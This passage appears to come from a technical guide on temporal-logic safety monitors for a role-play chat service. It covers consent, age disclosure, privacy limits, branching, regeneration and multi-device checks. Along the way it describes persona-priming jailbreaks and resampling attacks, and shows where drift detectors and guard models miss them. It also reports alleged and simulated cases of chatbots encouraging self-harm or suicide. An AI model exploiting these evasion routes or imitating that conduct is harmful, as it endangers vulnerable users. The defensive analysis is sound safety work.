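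The labeller will still make mistakes. If characters say "stop" or something similar on 2% of turns, and the labeller wrongly attributes 5% of those lines to the user, then 0.1% of turns, and about 18% of 200-turn sessions, contain a false stop. Conventions can reduce these errors. Many role-players already put out-of-character remarks in double brackets, and some tabletop groups use an "X-card", which a player taps to remove something from the game without explaining why.

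R2 depends on the user's age, but stories often mention characters' ages too. "I'm only fifteen" may disclose the user's age if the user writes it between scenes, but it does not if Mara's brother Tom says it and the story has already established that he is 15. First-person narration is the hardest case, because "I" can mean the user or the character, and a fifteen-year-old user may well choose to play a fifteen-year-old.

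Tom's age still matters because the service should have a separate rule that forbids romantic content about any character who is a minor, whatever the user's age. This rule needs its own latch, so that a three-year jump in the story does not lift the restriction.

R4 uses the server's clock, so time in the story doesn't affect when the next reminder is due, even if the narrator skips three weeks in one sentence or a single minute of a duel takes a whole evening to write. The reminder must also come from outside the story. If a robot character says it is only a machine, the service must still notify the user, because the remark is about the character.

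R3 is different because the fictional frame doesn't matter. If a character mentions a real person's home town, the user learns it just as they would outside the story. In general, the frame matters when a rule depends on what the user meant, as with an opt-in, a stop or a disclosure, but not when the harm comes from the information in the reply.

### Keeping user facts and story facts apart

The monitor can keep two records for each session. Here is an example from late in a long one:

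| User record | Story record |
|---|---|
| Consent: inactive since turn 212, "I need to stop, dinner's ready" | Characters: Mara, 29; Tom, 15 |
| Disclosure of being a minor: none | Story time: midnight, 3 March 1921 |
| Last reminder: 20:41, server clock | Place: the second-floor landing |
| Details revealed about Anna, the user's sister: employer, home town | Promise by the narrator: nobody will be hurt |

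Five rules determine which record can change and which takes priority:

1. Only events outside the story can change the user record. The exception is R3, for which the monitor records any detail in a released reply, whoever speaks it.
2. If the records conflict, the user record takes priority. While consent is inactive, the scene stays paused even if every character wants to go on.
3. Nothing in the story can clear a user fact. Tom's eighteenth birthday does not change the user's age.
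4. The user can change the story from outside it, for example by ruling out a subject or undoing a character's death.
5. If the frame is unclear, the monitor records a possible user fact as unknown, and the service decides whether to ask.

R1 then uses only propositions about the user:

- always (scene → (¬user-stop since (user-opt-in ∧ ¬user-stop)))

A short session shows the difference:

| Turn | What happens | User record | Story record |
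|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user opts in and creates Tom | consent active | Tom is 15 |
| 2 | Tom shouts "Stop!" at a coachman | no change | the coach halts |
| 3 | Tom tells a stranger, "I'm only fifteen" | no change | the stranger knows Tom's age |
| 4 | The narrator skips three weeks | no change | it is now late March |
| 5 | The user writes, "Stopping here, maths test tomorrow" | consent inactive; age unknown | the story pauses |

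A monitor with a single record could have ended the scene at turn 2, set the latch for R2 at turn 3 and reported a missed reminder at turn 4. Turn 5 contains a real request to stop and a hint about age. The hint is weak because adults also take maths tests, so it might justify an age check but should not set the latch.

This design shifts the difficulty to the labeller, which must identify the speaker and frame as well as the proposition. SpecGuard does this crudely by skipping quoted text in long user messages. But many role-players don't use quotation marks, and skipping quoted text in the model's replies would hide R3 disclosures. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on speaker and frame separately, using its own users' stories.

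### What summaries leave out

When a story outgrows the context window, many services replace the early turns with a summary. A good plot summary covers the hotel, the missing key and Tom's secret. It can easily leave out that the user stopped a scene at turn 40 or mentioned their age at turn 90, because neither is part of the plot. A summary can also confuse the user with their character, so that "the user's character is fifteen" becomes "the user is fifteen", or the reverse.

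The monitor should therefore never rebuild the user record from a summary. The record should be stored outside the conversation, like the bit for R1, and the service can copy it into the prompt with each new summary. OpenAI's "safety summaries" have a similar purpose.

A monitor can also discard earlier context by design. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues recommend limiting the memory of their disclosure signal by keeping only the highest-risk people and places, plus any that came up recently, and giving older disclosures less weight over time. This saves memory, but it doesn't suit R3. If each disclosure lost 1% of its weight per turn, three details from the start of a session would count as only 0.4 of a detail after 200 turns, although the user could still scroll up and read all three.

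### Two meanings of persona drift

Long role-play can also change how the model behaves. Researchers call this *persona drift*, but they use the term for two different things.

Persona drift can mean that a model moves away from its assigned character. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Kenneth Li and others found in 2024 that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause is that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that sycophancy, the tendency to give socially desirable answers, may worsen the drift.

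In the other sense, the model drifts away from its default character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. For a fiction service, the two kinds of drift are close to opposite failures. A model playing a pirate has drifted in the first sense if it starts giving advice in bullet points. The second kind matters more for safety, and it includes a model that keeps narrating in character when the user asks for real help.

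Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the second kind inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a lawyer, a ghost and a jester, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the model's activations for each role and for its normal assistant behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the average for normal behaviour minus the average over the roles the model fully adopted. They score a reply as ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's average activation and v is the axis. A high score means the model is acting like its usual assistant.

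The team then simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, each up to 15 turns long, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing help. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and with each of three simulated users.

The movement was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's score, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous reply. A model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, although that message also depends on the conversation so far.

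Other researchers measure drift without access to activations. *SPASM* (2026), which concerns simulated clients in dialogue, describes asking a character the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation at set turns. The program converts each answer into an embedding and computes

Drift_t = d_cos(emb(r_t), emb(r_0))

where r_0 is the first answer, r_t is the answer at turn t, and d_cos is the cosine distance between them. A live service would have to ask these questions in a hidden copy of the conversation, because a character who keeps explaining its motivation would spoil the story.

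An answer can change simply because the conversation is long. *ContextEcho* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of the conversation's content. At chosen points in a long coding session, the benchmark asks a model 25 questions, once with the real session as its history and once with filler. A judge scores the answers, and the drift is the filler score minus the session score. In another check, which needs no judge, the model has to output a single command with no introduction or formatting, and ordinary code tests whether it did.

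A fiction service could copy that last idea by requiring every out-of-story reply to begin with a fixed marker. Code could then check whether the model left the story when the user asked it to.

### Whether a drift score can feed a monitor

A drift score gives each turn a number, which a monitor could turn into a proposition such as "the reply is far from the assistant". There is moderate evidence that this would predict harm. Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations by having a model play a role and answer an unrelated question, then followed each with harmful requests. The score for the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at r = 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies close to the assistant end of the scale very rarely led to harmful answers.

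The remaining variation matters a lot in fiction. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In Llama, the roles furthest from the assistant on a closely related measure included a ghost, a wraith and a bard, so a fixed threshold would probably flag a ghost story with these characters on nearly every turn.

A normal score does not prove that a conversation is safe either. In one test, a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's score returned to the assistant range, but the model refused the next harmful request only half the time.

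The score may be more useful when the service knows which character the model should be playing. After the user stops a scene, the model should reply as the assistant, so a low score would suggest that it is still in the story. An operator could also use a low score to trigger a slower check by another model. Nobody has shown that either use works in a live service, and Lu and colleagues mention real-time measurement only as future work. Their tests used only simulated users and included no frontier models. Like an activation probe, the score requires access to the model's activations.

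The same measurement can also change the model's behaviour. In *activation capping*, the program raises the score whenever it falls below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the score is 3, the program adds 2v to the activation, which raises the score to 5. If the score is already 6, the program changes nothing. Capping at several layers at once reduced harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall results on four benchmarks. In a simulated conversation with a suicidal user, the uncapped Llama came to endorse the user's wish to die, while the capped version identified the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to contact other people.

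None of the four benchmarks measured fiction. Capping would probably make villains blander, because it pulls every reply towards the assistant persona. A service could turn it on only for replies outside the story, where the model doesn't need to play a character.

### Harm that stays on topic

Measuring distance from the opening topic misses attacks that stay on topic. In the persona-priming family of CRA-Bench, the user sets up a character and then asks for harmful content within that role, without having to change the subject. Each attack has a harmless counterpart with the same character but ordinary creative requests. Mishra and colleagues added this family to expose this weakness of drift signals.

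The detectors ranked the attacks above the harmless sessions with the following accuracy, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | AUROC, persona priming |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of drift, disclosures and refusals | 0.268 |
| Drift from the opening topic, highest turn | 0.653 |
| CRA-Net using only the drift signal | 0.632 |
| CRA-Net | 0.864 |
| CRA-Net without its training against length clues | 0.965 |
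| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, full transcript | 1.000 |

Drift alone scored 0.999 on fragmented requests, so a character frame removes most of the signal's value. On role-play, the weighted sum did even worse than drift alone, so at least one of the other two signals must have ranked the sessions the wrong way. The disclosure signal is the more likely cause, since creative writing is full of names and places.

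CRA-Net's training data included other persona-priming sessions. When the team left that attack family out of training, CRA-Net's score fell to 0.745, and the variant CRA-Net DA scored 0.705. A third version, which makes the network's internal states vary in similar ways across attack families, scored 0.984. But it scored only 0.461 when the team instead left out a different family, harmful requests hidden among long distractions. An operator can't know in advance which family will be missing from the training data, so the 0.984 is not a strong reason to choose this version.

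The two guard models' perfect scores suggest that a model that reads the whole text can easily recognise these attacks. The scores may also reflect the short synthetic sessions in the test, since Llama Guard 3 did much worse on human-written attacks of a different kind.

A temporal-logic monitor can solve this by labeling what a reply contains, regardless of who says it. SpecGuard's "procedural detail" proposition works this way. Working instructions for a weapon are equally usable whether a chemist character or the narrator gives them, so the rule that forbids them should not refer to the fictional frame.

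### When the baseline moves

A story can become more extreme so gradually that no turn stands out. Suppose a classifier scores each reply's violence from 0 to 1, and the score rises by 0.01 per turn. A monitor that compares each reply with the average of the previous five finds a difference of only 0.03 every time. Over 60 turns, the score can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without triggering an alarm.

Comparing each reply with the opening turns would catch this, but it would also flag any thriller that begins quietly. A better reference point is what the user agreed to. When the user opts in, the service can record a limit for each kind of content, such as "violence: moderate". The rule is then:

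- always (the reply's level ≤ the agreed level)

Only the user can change the agreed level, and only from outside the story. The monitor compares each reply with that same level, so it no longer matters if the story changes in sixty small steps. The service also needs a maximum that no user can raise, since a user may agree to one small increase after another.

Gradual change can affect the labeller too. A language model that reads 20 violent turns may rate the next one as mild by comparison. To prevent this, the labeller should rate the level of each reply without the earlier turns, against written examples. It still needs the earlier turns to judge other propositions, such as those that depend on what "yes, let's do that" refers to.

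### Dark fiction that the rules permit

Murder, cruelty and despair are ordinary subjects for fiction. A filter trained to detect harmful content may flag them even when the operator allows them, and a long crime story has hundreds of passages it could flag.

Some newer guard models take the operator's written policy as input. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on that policy. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. It changed 64% of the time for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, 82% when that model could reason first, and only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model. They conclude that these models rely partly on general ideas of what is unsafe instead of the rules they are given.

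That test did not use long stories, so the percentages may differ for fiction. The results still show that an operator cannot permit violence just by leaving it out of the policy. Before launch, the operator should run the same test on permitted stories and count how many the guard model flags.

The team's own guard model first analyses the user's intent, partly to detect harmful requests disguised as role-play, and then looks for a rule that applies. It has to identify the rule that a conversation breaks, which makes false alarms easier to find because a reviewer can compare the flagged passage with a specific sentence of the policy.

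The distinction between meaning and content also applies here. The fictional frame makes it acceptable for a character to threaten another character, lie or plan a robbery. No frame makes usable instructions, a real person's private details or sexual content involving minors acceptable. Encouraging self-harm is harder to classify. A novel can portray a character who encourages another to self-harm, but in a long companion chat, the user reading those words may be in danger. The service should therefore check the user record, and the model should not play such a scene if the user has talked about suicide outside the story.

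### Companion cases in court

Several families and American states have sued chatbot companies over long conversations with companions, characters and assistants. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a court-records review published by an app developer, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Most of what the public knows about the conversations therefore comes from allegations.

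The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that the app caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) granted the defendants' motions to dismiss only in part. As is normal at this early stage, the court assumed that her factual allegations were true, so the order does not establish what happened.

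The order did address two legal questions. MTSU, a university site on the First Amendment, reported that Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". Conway also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Moen notes that the order's examples of defects included the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting problems. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dismissed the case permanently that October, so no court decided either question on full evidence.

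Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, whose unredacted text became public in October 2026, alleges that the company's characters encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour and noted that the company had since added safety measures. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety and that its models make users dependent by flattering them and imitating emotion (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court had ruled on the states' claims against OpenAI by late October.

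OpenAI has since worked on its safeguards for long conversations. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. An age limit on a whole feature is simpler than R2 because it doesn't depend on what a user says in a story, but it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

Voluntary limits can also be removed. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case, warning that the limits for minors were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026). They also asked for protection of the private conversations the company holds, including those about users' mental health and relationships.

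The second concern applies to any service that keeps a user record. A list of users who said they were minors, with their exact words, is useful to a monitor but dangerous if someone who would misuse it gets access. An operator should store only the words needed to justify each fact, restrict who can read them, and set a date for deleting them.

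## Edited, regenerated and parallel branches

So far, each session has been a single sequence of turns, but many chat services don't limit users to one. Editing an earlier message starts a new continuation from that point, and regenerating a reply gives the same message a second answer. Users can also fork a chat into two copies, open several chats side by side, or turn on a memory feature that carries facts from one chat to the next. Each path through an edited, regenerated or forked conversation is a *branch*.

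The model may have access to only one branch at a time. *ChatGraPhT* (2025) describes an interface that sends the model only the messages on the path from the start of the conversation to the new prompt. If the user said "stop" on another branch, the service has to take that into account because the model cannot.

### State at every node

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a tool that manages conversations much as programmers manage versions of code. A checkpoint is a fixed copy of the messages so far, and a branch adds new messages to a checkpoint. A branch can start from another branch, so the conversation forms a tree.

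A monitor can use the same tree. Each turn is a node, and the monitor stores its state there after processing the turn. A new turn starts from the state of its parent, the turn directly before it on the same branch:

state(turn) = update(state(parent), propositions at the turn)

In the following example, the user opts in at turn 2 and plays until turn 3, then goes back and replaces message 2 with a question about the plot. The new branch continues with turns 2′ and 3′:

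| Turn | Parent | Propositions | Consent, stored at each node | Consent, one running bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {} | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | {opt-in, scene} | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | {scene} | 1 | 1 |
| 2′ | 1 | {} | 0 | 1 |
| 3′ | 2′ | {scene} | 0, violation | 1, no violation found |

A monitor that keeps one running bit misses the violation at turn 3′ because the bit still reflects an opt-in that the user has edited out. Storing the state at every node avoids this and takes only a few bytes per turn. It also handles limits that the user sets during the conversation. If the user agreed to more violence at turn 30 and then returns to turn 20, the earlier limit applies again.

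The labeller has to follow the same path, because "Yes, let's do that" at turn 3′ refers to the model's proposal at turn 2′, even if the model proposed something else at turn 3 a minute earlier.

The tool can also copy chosen messages from one branch into another. If a copied message contains an opt-in, the monitor should not treat it as new consent, because the user agreed to a different scene.

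### Facts that outlive a deleted message

A monitor must keep some facts when a user returns to an earlier turn. Suppose a user writes "I'm only fifteen", the service withholds a romantic reply, and the user deletes the message and tries again. The new branch doesn't contain the disclosure, but the user's age has not changed. The monitor should therefore store the disclosure with the account, where editing the conversation cannot remove it.

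Coding assistants similarly separate the conversation from the code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code users can rewind the conversation, the code or both. Rewinding only the conversation leaves the changed files as they are. In interactive fiction, returning to turn 4 undoes later story events, but it doesn't change what the user has read, who the user is or how much time has passed.

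Under R4, restoring too much can cause both false alarms and missed violations. Suppose a session starts at 18:00 and the service gives a reminder at 20:30. At 21:15, the user returns to a turn from 18:10. If the monitor restores the clock stored at that turn, it finds no reminder in the last three hours and raises a false alarm. A fork can cause the monitor to miss a violation. If it treats each fork as a new session, a user who forks the chat every two hours never gets a reminder.

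R1 needs a mixture. In Claude Code, permissions that the user granted for the session carry over to a copy in the same process, but not to a copy in a new process. For consent, the choice should depend on what the user meant. "I need to stop, dinner's ready" applies to every branch of the story, while an opt-in applies only to the branches that continue from it. This gives a simple condition:

- A scene may continue if its branch contains an opt-in made later, by the server's clock, than the last stop on any branch of the story.

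The condition is conservative. If the service mistakes a character's "Stop!" for the user's and the user edits the line to make the speaker clear, the service will still ask whether to resume, and the user will have to send one extra message.

| Rule | Where the service keeps the state | After a return to an earlier turn | How states from several branches combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | opt-ins per branch, stops for the whole story | later opt-ins no longer count, stops still do | a stop on any branch pauses all of them, and each needs a new opt-in |
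| R2 | account | nothing changes | one disclosure on any branch restricts all of them |
| R3 | account, with one set of details for each real person | nothing changes | the union of the sets |
| R4 | one clock per open session, which forks inherit | nothing changes | the older reminder time applies |

R4 could use one clock for the whole account, since a reminder in any window gives the user the same information. A separate clock for each window is safer because the user may not have looked at the other window.

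The service should also tell the user when a limit comes from another branch. Otherwise, someone who has deleted the first three answers about Anna will get a refusal that the messages on the screen don't explain.

This policy is based on the wording of the rules, and no experiments have directly tested monitoring on edited, regenerated or forked chats. Mishra and colleagues' benchmark, for example, has no branches. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari tested branching on 30 programming scenarios, but they measured answer quality, which rose by 2.5%, and context length, which fell from 31 messages to 13. A shorter context may keep irrelevant messages from affecting a model's answers, but it also leaves out any stop or disclosure on the omitted branches.

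### Two branches that break R3 together

Suppose the model reveals Anna's full name, employer and home town on one branch, and her age, school and car on another. Each branch stays within R3's limit of three details, so a monitor that checks each branch separately finds no violation, even though the user now has all six.

R3 limits the total, so its verdict depends on a set of traces. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term *hyperproperty* for rules of this kind. An ordinary property is a set of allowed traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of traces. In one of the paper's examples, which is very close to R3, a system splits a secret into k shares and must never output all k of them across all its executions combined.

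A rule is k-safety if k finite traces are always enough to prove a violation. R3 is 4-safety because it takes four details to break it, and each may come from a different branch. The witness for an alarm may therefore have to include turns from four branches.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a general method for monitoring such rules. The monitor stores every trace it has observed and, for each ordered group of n traces, the state of an automaton that checks the group. With n = 4 and 20 branches, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 groups. R3 doesn't need this method, because it depends only on which details the user has received. The union of those details across branches takes no extra memory, however many branches there are.

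An operator who uses a general tool anyway should check how it compares branches of different lengths. In the finite-trace version that Finkbeiner presents, the monitor stops comparing when the shortest trace in the group ends. If one branch has 3 turns and another reveals the car at turn 9, the monitor never counts the car. Padding the short branch with empty turns would fix this.

Other rules have no such shortcut. For example, whether the service refuses a question should not depend on the secret it is protecting. If two runs contain the same questions but Anna has a different car in each, the service should refuse at the same turns in both. A monitor can check this only by comparing pairs of runs. Real conversations about Anna contain only her actual car, so the operator would have to create the second run with an invented car.

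Because the tree's branches share their opening turns, the service can store each shared opening once, which Finkbeiner lists among the ways to speed up monitoring. Checking a finished tree takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size, even for rules that combine "for every branch" with "there is a branch". On general graphs, each switch between the two makes the check exponentially harder.

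### What observed branches cannot prove

If 40 branches together reveal only three details, the monitor has found no violation of R3, but the model might still reveal a fourth on branch 41. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) explain the general problem in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*. When a rule covers every pair of executions, a monitor can detect a violation but can't confirm that the system complies, because it can't know whether it has observed every execution.

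Clarkson and Schneider's theory assumes an observer who can reset the system at any time and start another execution. A user with a regenerate button can do nearly the same. *Monitoring hyperproperties with circuits* (2022) notes that existing monitoring methods often assume the monitor can restart an execution or has access to all executions. A chat service can restart the model from any turn, but it cannot collect every possible branch.

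For some rules, observed branches cannot prove a violation. One example is the rule that the user must be able to leave a story from any point. It requires that for every branch there is another that starts the same way and ends with the story paused. If no such branch has been observed, the rule may still hold, because perhaps nobody has tried to leave. Stucki and colleagues prove that, for a large class of rules of the form "for every trace there is another", no finite set of observations can determine whether the rule holds.

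Branching-time logic can express the rule about leaving. The best-known version, computation tree logic (CTL), represents the future as a tree and marks whether a claim concerns all paths (A) or at least one (E). In CTL, the rule is AG EF paused, which means that from every reachable point, at least one continuation leads to a pause.

To check such a formula, a program needs a model of everything the system could do. Nikolaou and colleagues built a plan checker that can derive this model before execution, because an agent's plan is a short program with known steps. In the model, each loop can always either run another round or exit, so the model also includes executions that could never happen. This is cautious for a rule about all paths, because the checker may reject a safe plan but keeps potential violations across loop executions. It could be a mistake for AG EF paused, because the model's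 only path to a paused state might be one of the impossible executions.

An open conversation has no comparable model, since the user can type anything. But an operator can model the code around the language model, such as the stop button, the consent record and the step that releases replies, and assume that the language model may do anything. The check could then show that pressing the button always pauses the story, but not that the labeller recognises a typed request, so the operator still needs to monitor the branches that occur. Stucki and colleagues call this combination of observation and analysis gray-box monitoring.

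### Regenerating until a violation appears

Regeneration lets users repeat a small risk as often as they like. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in 50 tries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the service checks each reply before releasing it and the labeller misses 5% of violations, the chance that the user sees one falls to about 2.5%. The reduction is smaller if the model keeps using a phrase that the labeller doesn't recognise.

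Repeated sampling produces failures in practice. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent one model the same safety prompts 100 times each at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the replies are). The average failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to about 7.6% at temperature 1. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) warns that, for borderline prompts, an attacker can repeat the request until the model complies.

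An average can hide large differences between prompts, however. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated a separate probability of bad behaviour for each query and found that the largest observed one rises predictably with the number of queries. The same 1% average can arise in very different ways:

| Chance of a violation | 50 regenerations of one message | 50 unrelated messages, one try each |
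|---|---|---|
| 1% for every message | 39% | 39% |
| 10% for one message in ten, otherwise zero | 10% | 39% |
| 100% for one message in 100, otherwise zero | 1% | 39% |

In the last row, regenerating is almost useless to an attacker, but trying new messages works as well as ever. Rewordings of the same request fall somewhere between the two columns, so a limit on regenerations should also cover edits.

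With a limit of five tries, a 1% risk per try adds up to about 5%. But if the service counts tries separately for each message, changing one word or forking the chat resets the count. The service should instead keep one count per account for each rule, so that every branch adds to it. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor for tool-using agents that tracks repeated unsafe attempts, the entities exposed so far, the permissions granted and the total cost. With this memory, the monitor caught the critical step in all 95 unsafe test sessions, compared with none without it, and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate ones. The team wrote these sessions itself, and each was a fixed sequence of steps, so the result shows that the memory mattered but not how well the count would work across branches.

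Most people regenerate a reply because they don't like the prose, so the service should count withheld replies rather than regenerations. One withheld reply is still weak evidence, because false alarms also accumulate as a user regenerates. But if the labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a user who regenerates 50 times has only a 1.4% chance of three or more false alarms. Three withheld replies under the same rule could therefore be enough for the service to block further attempts at that request.

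Regenerating a reply leaves the user's message unchanged, so a sequential test should count each user message once and assess the replies separately. Otherwise, repeated flags on the same message would soon raise an alarm about a harmless user.

### Several devices or agents at once

A user may have the same story open on a phone and a laptop. They say stop on the phone, but the server that writes replies for the laptop releases another scene before it receives the message. A log sorted by time shows a violation of R1, although the server had no record of the stop when it released the scene.

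*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic for decisions of this kind. The logic adds an operator @A to past-time temporal logic, where @A(φ) is true if φ held at participant A's latest event visible to the decision-maker. An event is visible if a message, or a chain of messages, has carried information about it to the decision-maker.

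Bollig's main example is a group of agents that review code. One agent runs tests, and another decides whether to merge a patch. The tests pass, and the second agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the second agent makes its decision before that report arrives. The condition for merging is met because the latest result visible to the second agent is a pass. The condition also requires the result to be for the current version of the patch, so that an old pass can't justify merging new code.

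For the interactive-fiction service, let Record be the component that stores opt-ins and stops. Before releasing a scene, the server would check that @Record(¬stop since opt-in) holds and that the opt-in applies to the current branch.

Each message between components carries a vector clock, which lists how many of each participant's events the sender has registered. It also carries the latest truth values for those participants. The receiver copies a value only if the sender's count for that participant is higher than its own. If Record reports an opt-in and then a stop, but the reports arrive in reverse order, the opt-in can't overwrite the stop.

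Bollig proved that the values computed this way match the definition of the logic, and checked the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. For the code-review condition, monitoring takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a small test, a coding agent successfully wrote a similar condition from a prose description in all three runs. In one run it first put "since" outside the @ operator, which checked the wrong participant's history, but its own tests exposed the mistake.

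The logic helps an auditor distinguish a server that ignored a stop from one that had not received it. The user gets an unwanted scene in both cases, so the server should check Record's current state immediately before releasing a scene. This leaves only a very short gap between the check and the release.

R3 needs a stricter method. Suppose the model has revealed two details about Anna, and replies on two devices are each about to reveal another. If both servers check the record before either updates it, both replies pass and the total reaches four, one over the limit. To prevent this, the service has to check and update the record in a single step. The first reply then brings the total to three, and the second fails the check.

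### What to keep about an account

Account-wide state is simple for R2 and R3 because the service can list the relevant facts in advance. Open-ended attacks that a user spreads over many sessions are harder to detect. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks, including one that reconstructs sensitive information from many harmless questions. The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios, and the second includes attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions. A language model that judged each session separately had about half the detection rate on the second set that it had on the first. The rate also fell by about half for a model that read all the sessions together, although the text fitted easily into its context window.

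A third method ranked the messages and passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments to the model. It was the only method that kept its detection rate on both sets. The tests used a single family of models, so this is early evidence, but it suggests that a service does not need to keep or reread everything. Joining sessions also creates a risk, because harmless lines from different chats may combine into an instruction that manipulates the model reading them.

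Keeping less data is also better for privacy. Stucki and colleagues discuss data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that a program should collect and process only the data it uses. R3 needs an identifier for each person and six bits, not the conversations. Even this short record is sensitive, since it lists the real people a user has asked about. Erasing it at the user's request would also reset R3's limit, so the operator needs to decide in advance how long to keep it.

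Shared accounts make R2 less accurate. If a child discloses their age on a family account, the service will withhold romantic content from the parents too. Separate profiles help, but only if the child can't open a parent's profile. R3 should still cover the whole account, because everyone who uses it can read the same history.

A user can open a second account and get three details from each, and nothing stored in the first account can prevent this. Two friends with an account each can do the same. The service could try to link accounts through identity checks or device data, but it would have to collect far more information about every user and still couldn't detect the friends.

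For R3, the operator can avoid the problem by choosing three details about each person in advance and never revealing the other three to anyone. As long as the check on each reply works, no combination of branches, accounts or friends can then obtain a fourth detail from the service. The check needs no record of earlier disclosures. But if Anna's school is one of the withheld details, a user with a good reason to ask for it won't get it, even if it is the first thing they ask.

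## Testing the monitor and the system around it

Suppose the interactive-fiction service runs for a month and the monitor reports no violations. This is good news only if the program applies each formula correctly, the labels match what people actually wrote, and the formulas mean what the policy's author intended. These claims need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail for R1 |
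|---|---|---|
| The monitor implements the formula | proof or exhaustive test | the program leaves the consent bit on after a stop |
| The labels match the conversation | error rates measured against human labels | the labeller misses "Let's call it a night" |
| The formula says what the policy means | review and worked examples | the formula uses "once opt-in", so a stop has no effect |

The same division helps when a user reports a violation that the monitor missed. A reviewer labels the relevant turns by hand and compares the labels with the trace. If they differ, the labeller made a mistake. If they agree, the reviewer evaluates the formula by hand. If this shows a violation, the program has a bug. If the formula permits the session, the formula itself is probably wrong.

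### What the correctness proofs cover

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is *sound*, meaning that when it reports that a formula is violated or satisfied, no continuation of the conversation could make that report false. The theorem assumes a perfect labeller, but none of the six models they tested as labellers was perfect.

TRAC is not complete, so it can report "undecided" when the outcome is already certain. For example, progression alone would not detect the conflict between a rule that requires a recap and one that forbids it after a stop. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument by Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone that such cases rarely occur in real specifications.

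TRAC's experiments do not test the monitor program either. In the auditing experiments, the verdicts treated as correct came from TRAC itself, run on perfect labels, so the scores measure the effect of labelling errors. A bug in the monitor or a badly written formula would have affected both these verdicts and the ones being scored in the same way, and gone unnoticed.

The theorem for SpecGuard is stronger in one respect. Li and colleagues prove that the automaton accepts a finite trace if and only if the trace satisfies the formula, so the monitor finds every match and reports no false ones. But the proof covers only SpecGuard's two templates, for patterns within one turn or across two neighbouring turns. An operator who added R1, which uses "since", would need a new proof or a separate test.

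Li and colleagues prove that a live monitor and a later audit agree, but the proof also assumes that the labeller always gives the same text the same labels. SpecGuard's text patterns meet this condition, but a language model may label the same message differently the second time. An operator who uses a language model as the labeller should save the live labels and use them in the audit.

### Testing every case

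The monitors for R1 to R3 are small enough to test completely. R1 has one bit of state and three propositions. The propositions allow eight sets per turn, so 16 cases cover every possible update. R2 has eight cases. R3 has 64 possible states and 64 possible sets of details in a reply, which makes 4,096 cases. The tester also has to check the starting values.

The expected answers should come from a separate program that applies the definition of each operator to the whole trace. A test that reuses the monitor's code will repeat its mistakes. Running both programs on random traces of several hundred turns is also worthwhile, in case the monitor keeps state that its designer forgot about.

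Most mistakes with R4 will be near the deadline, so the test should include reminders just before three hours, at exactly three hours and just after. It should also restart the server partway through a session and run a session across the change to summer time.

### SpecGuard's integrity checks

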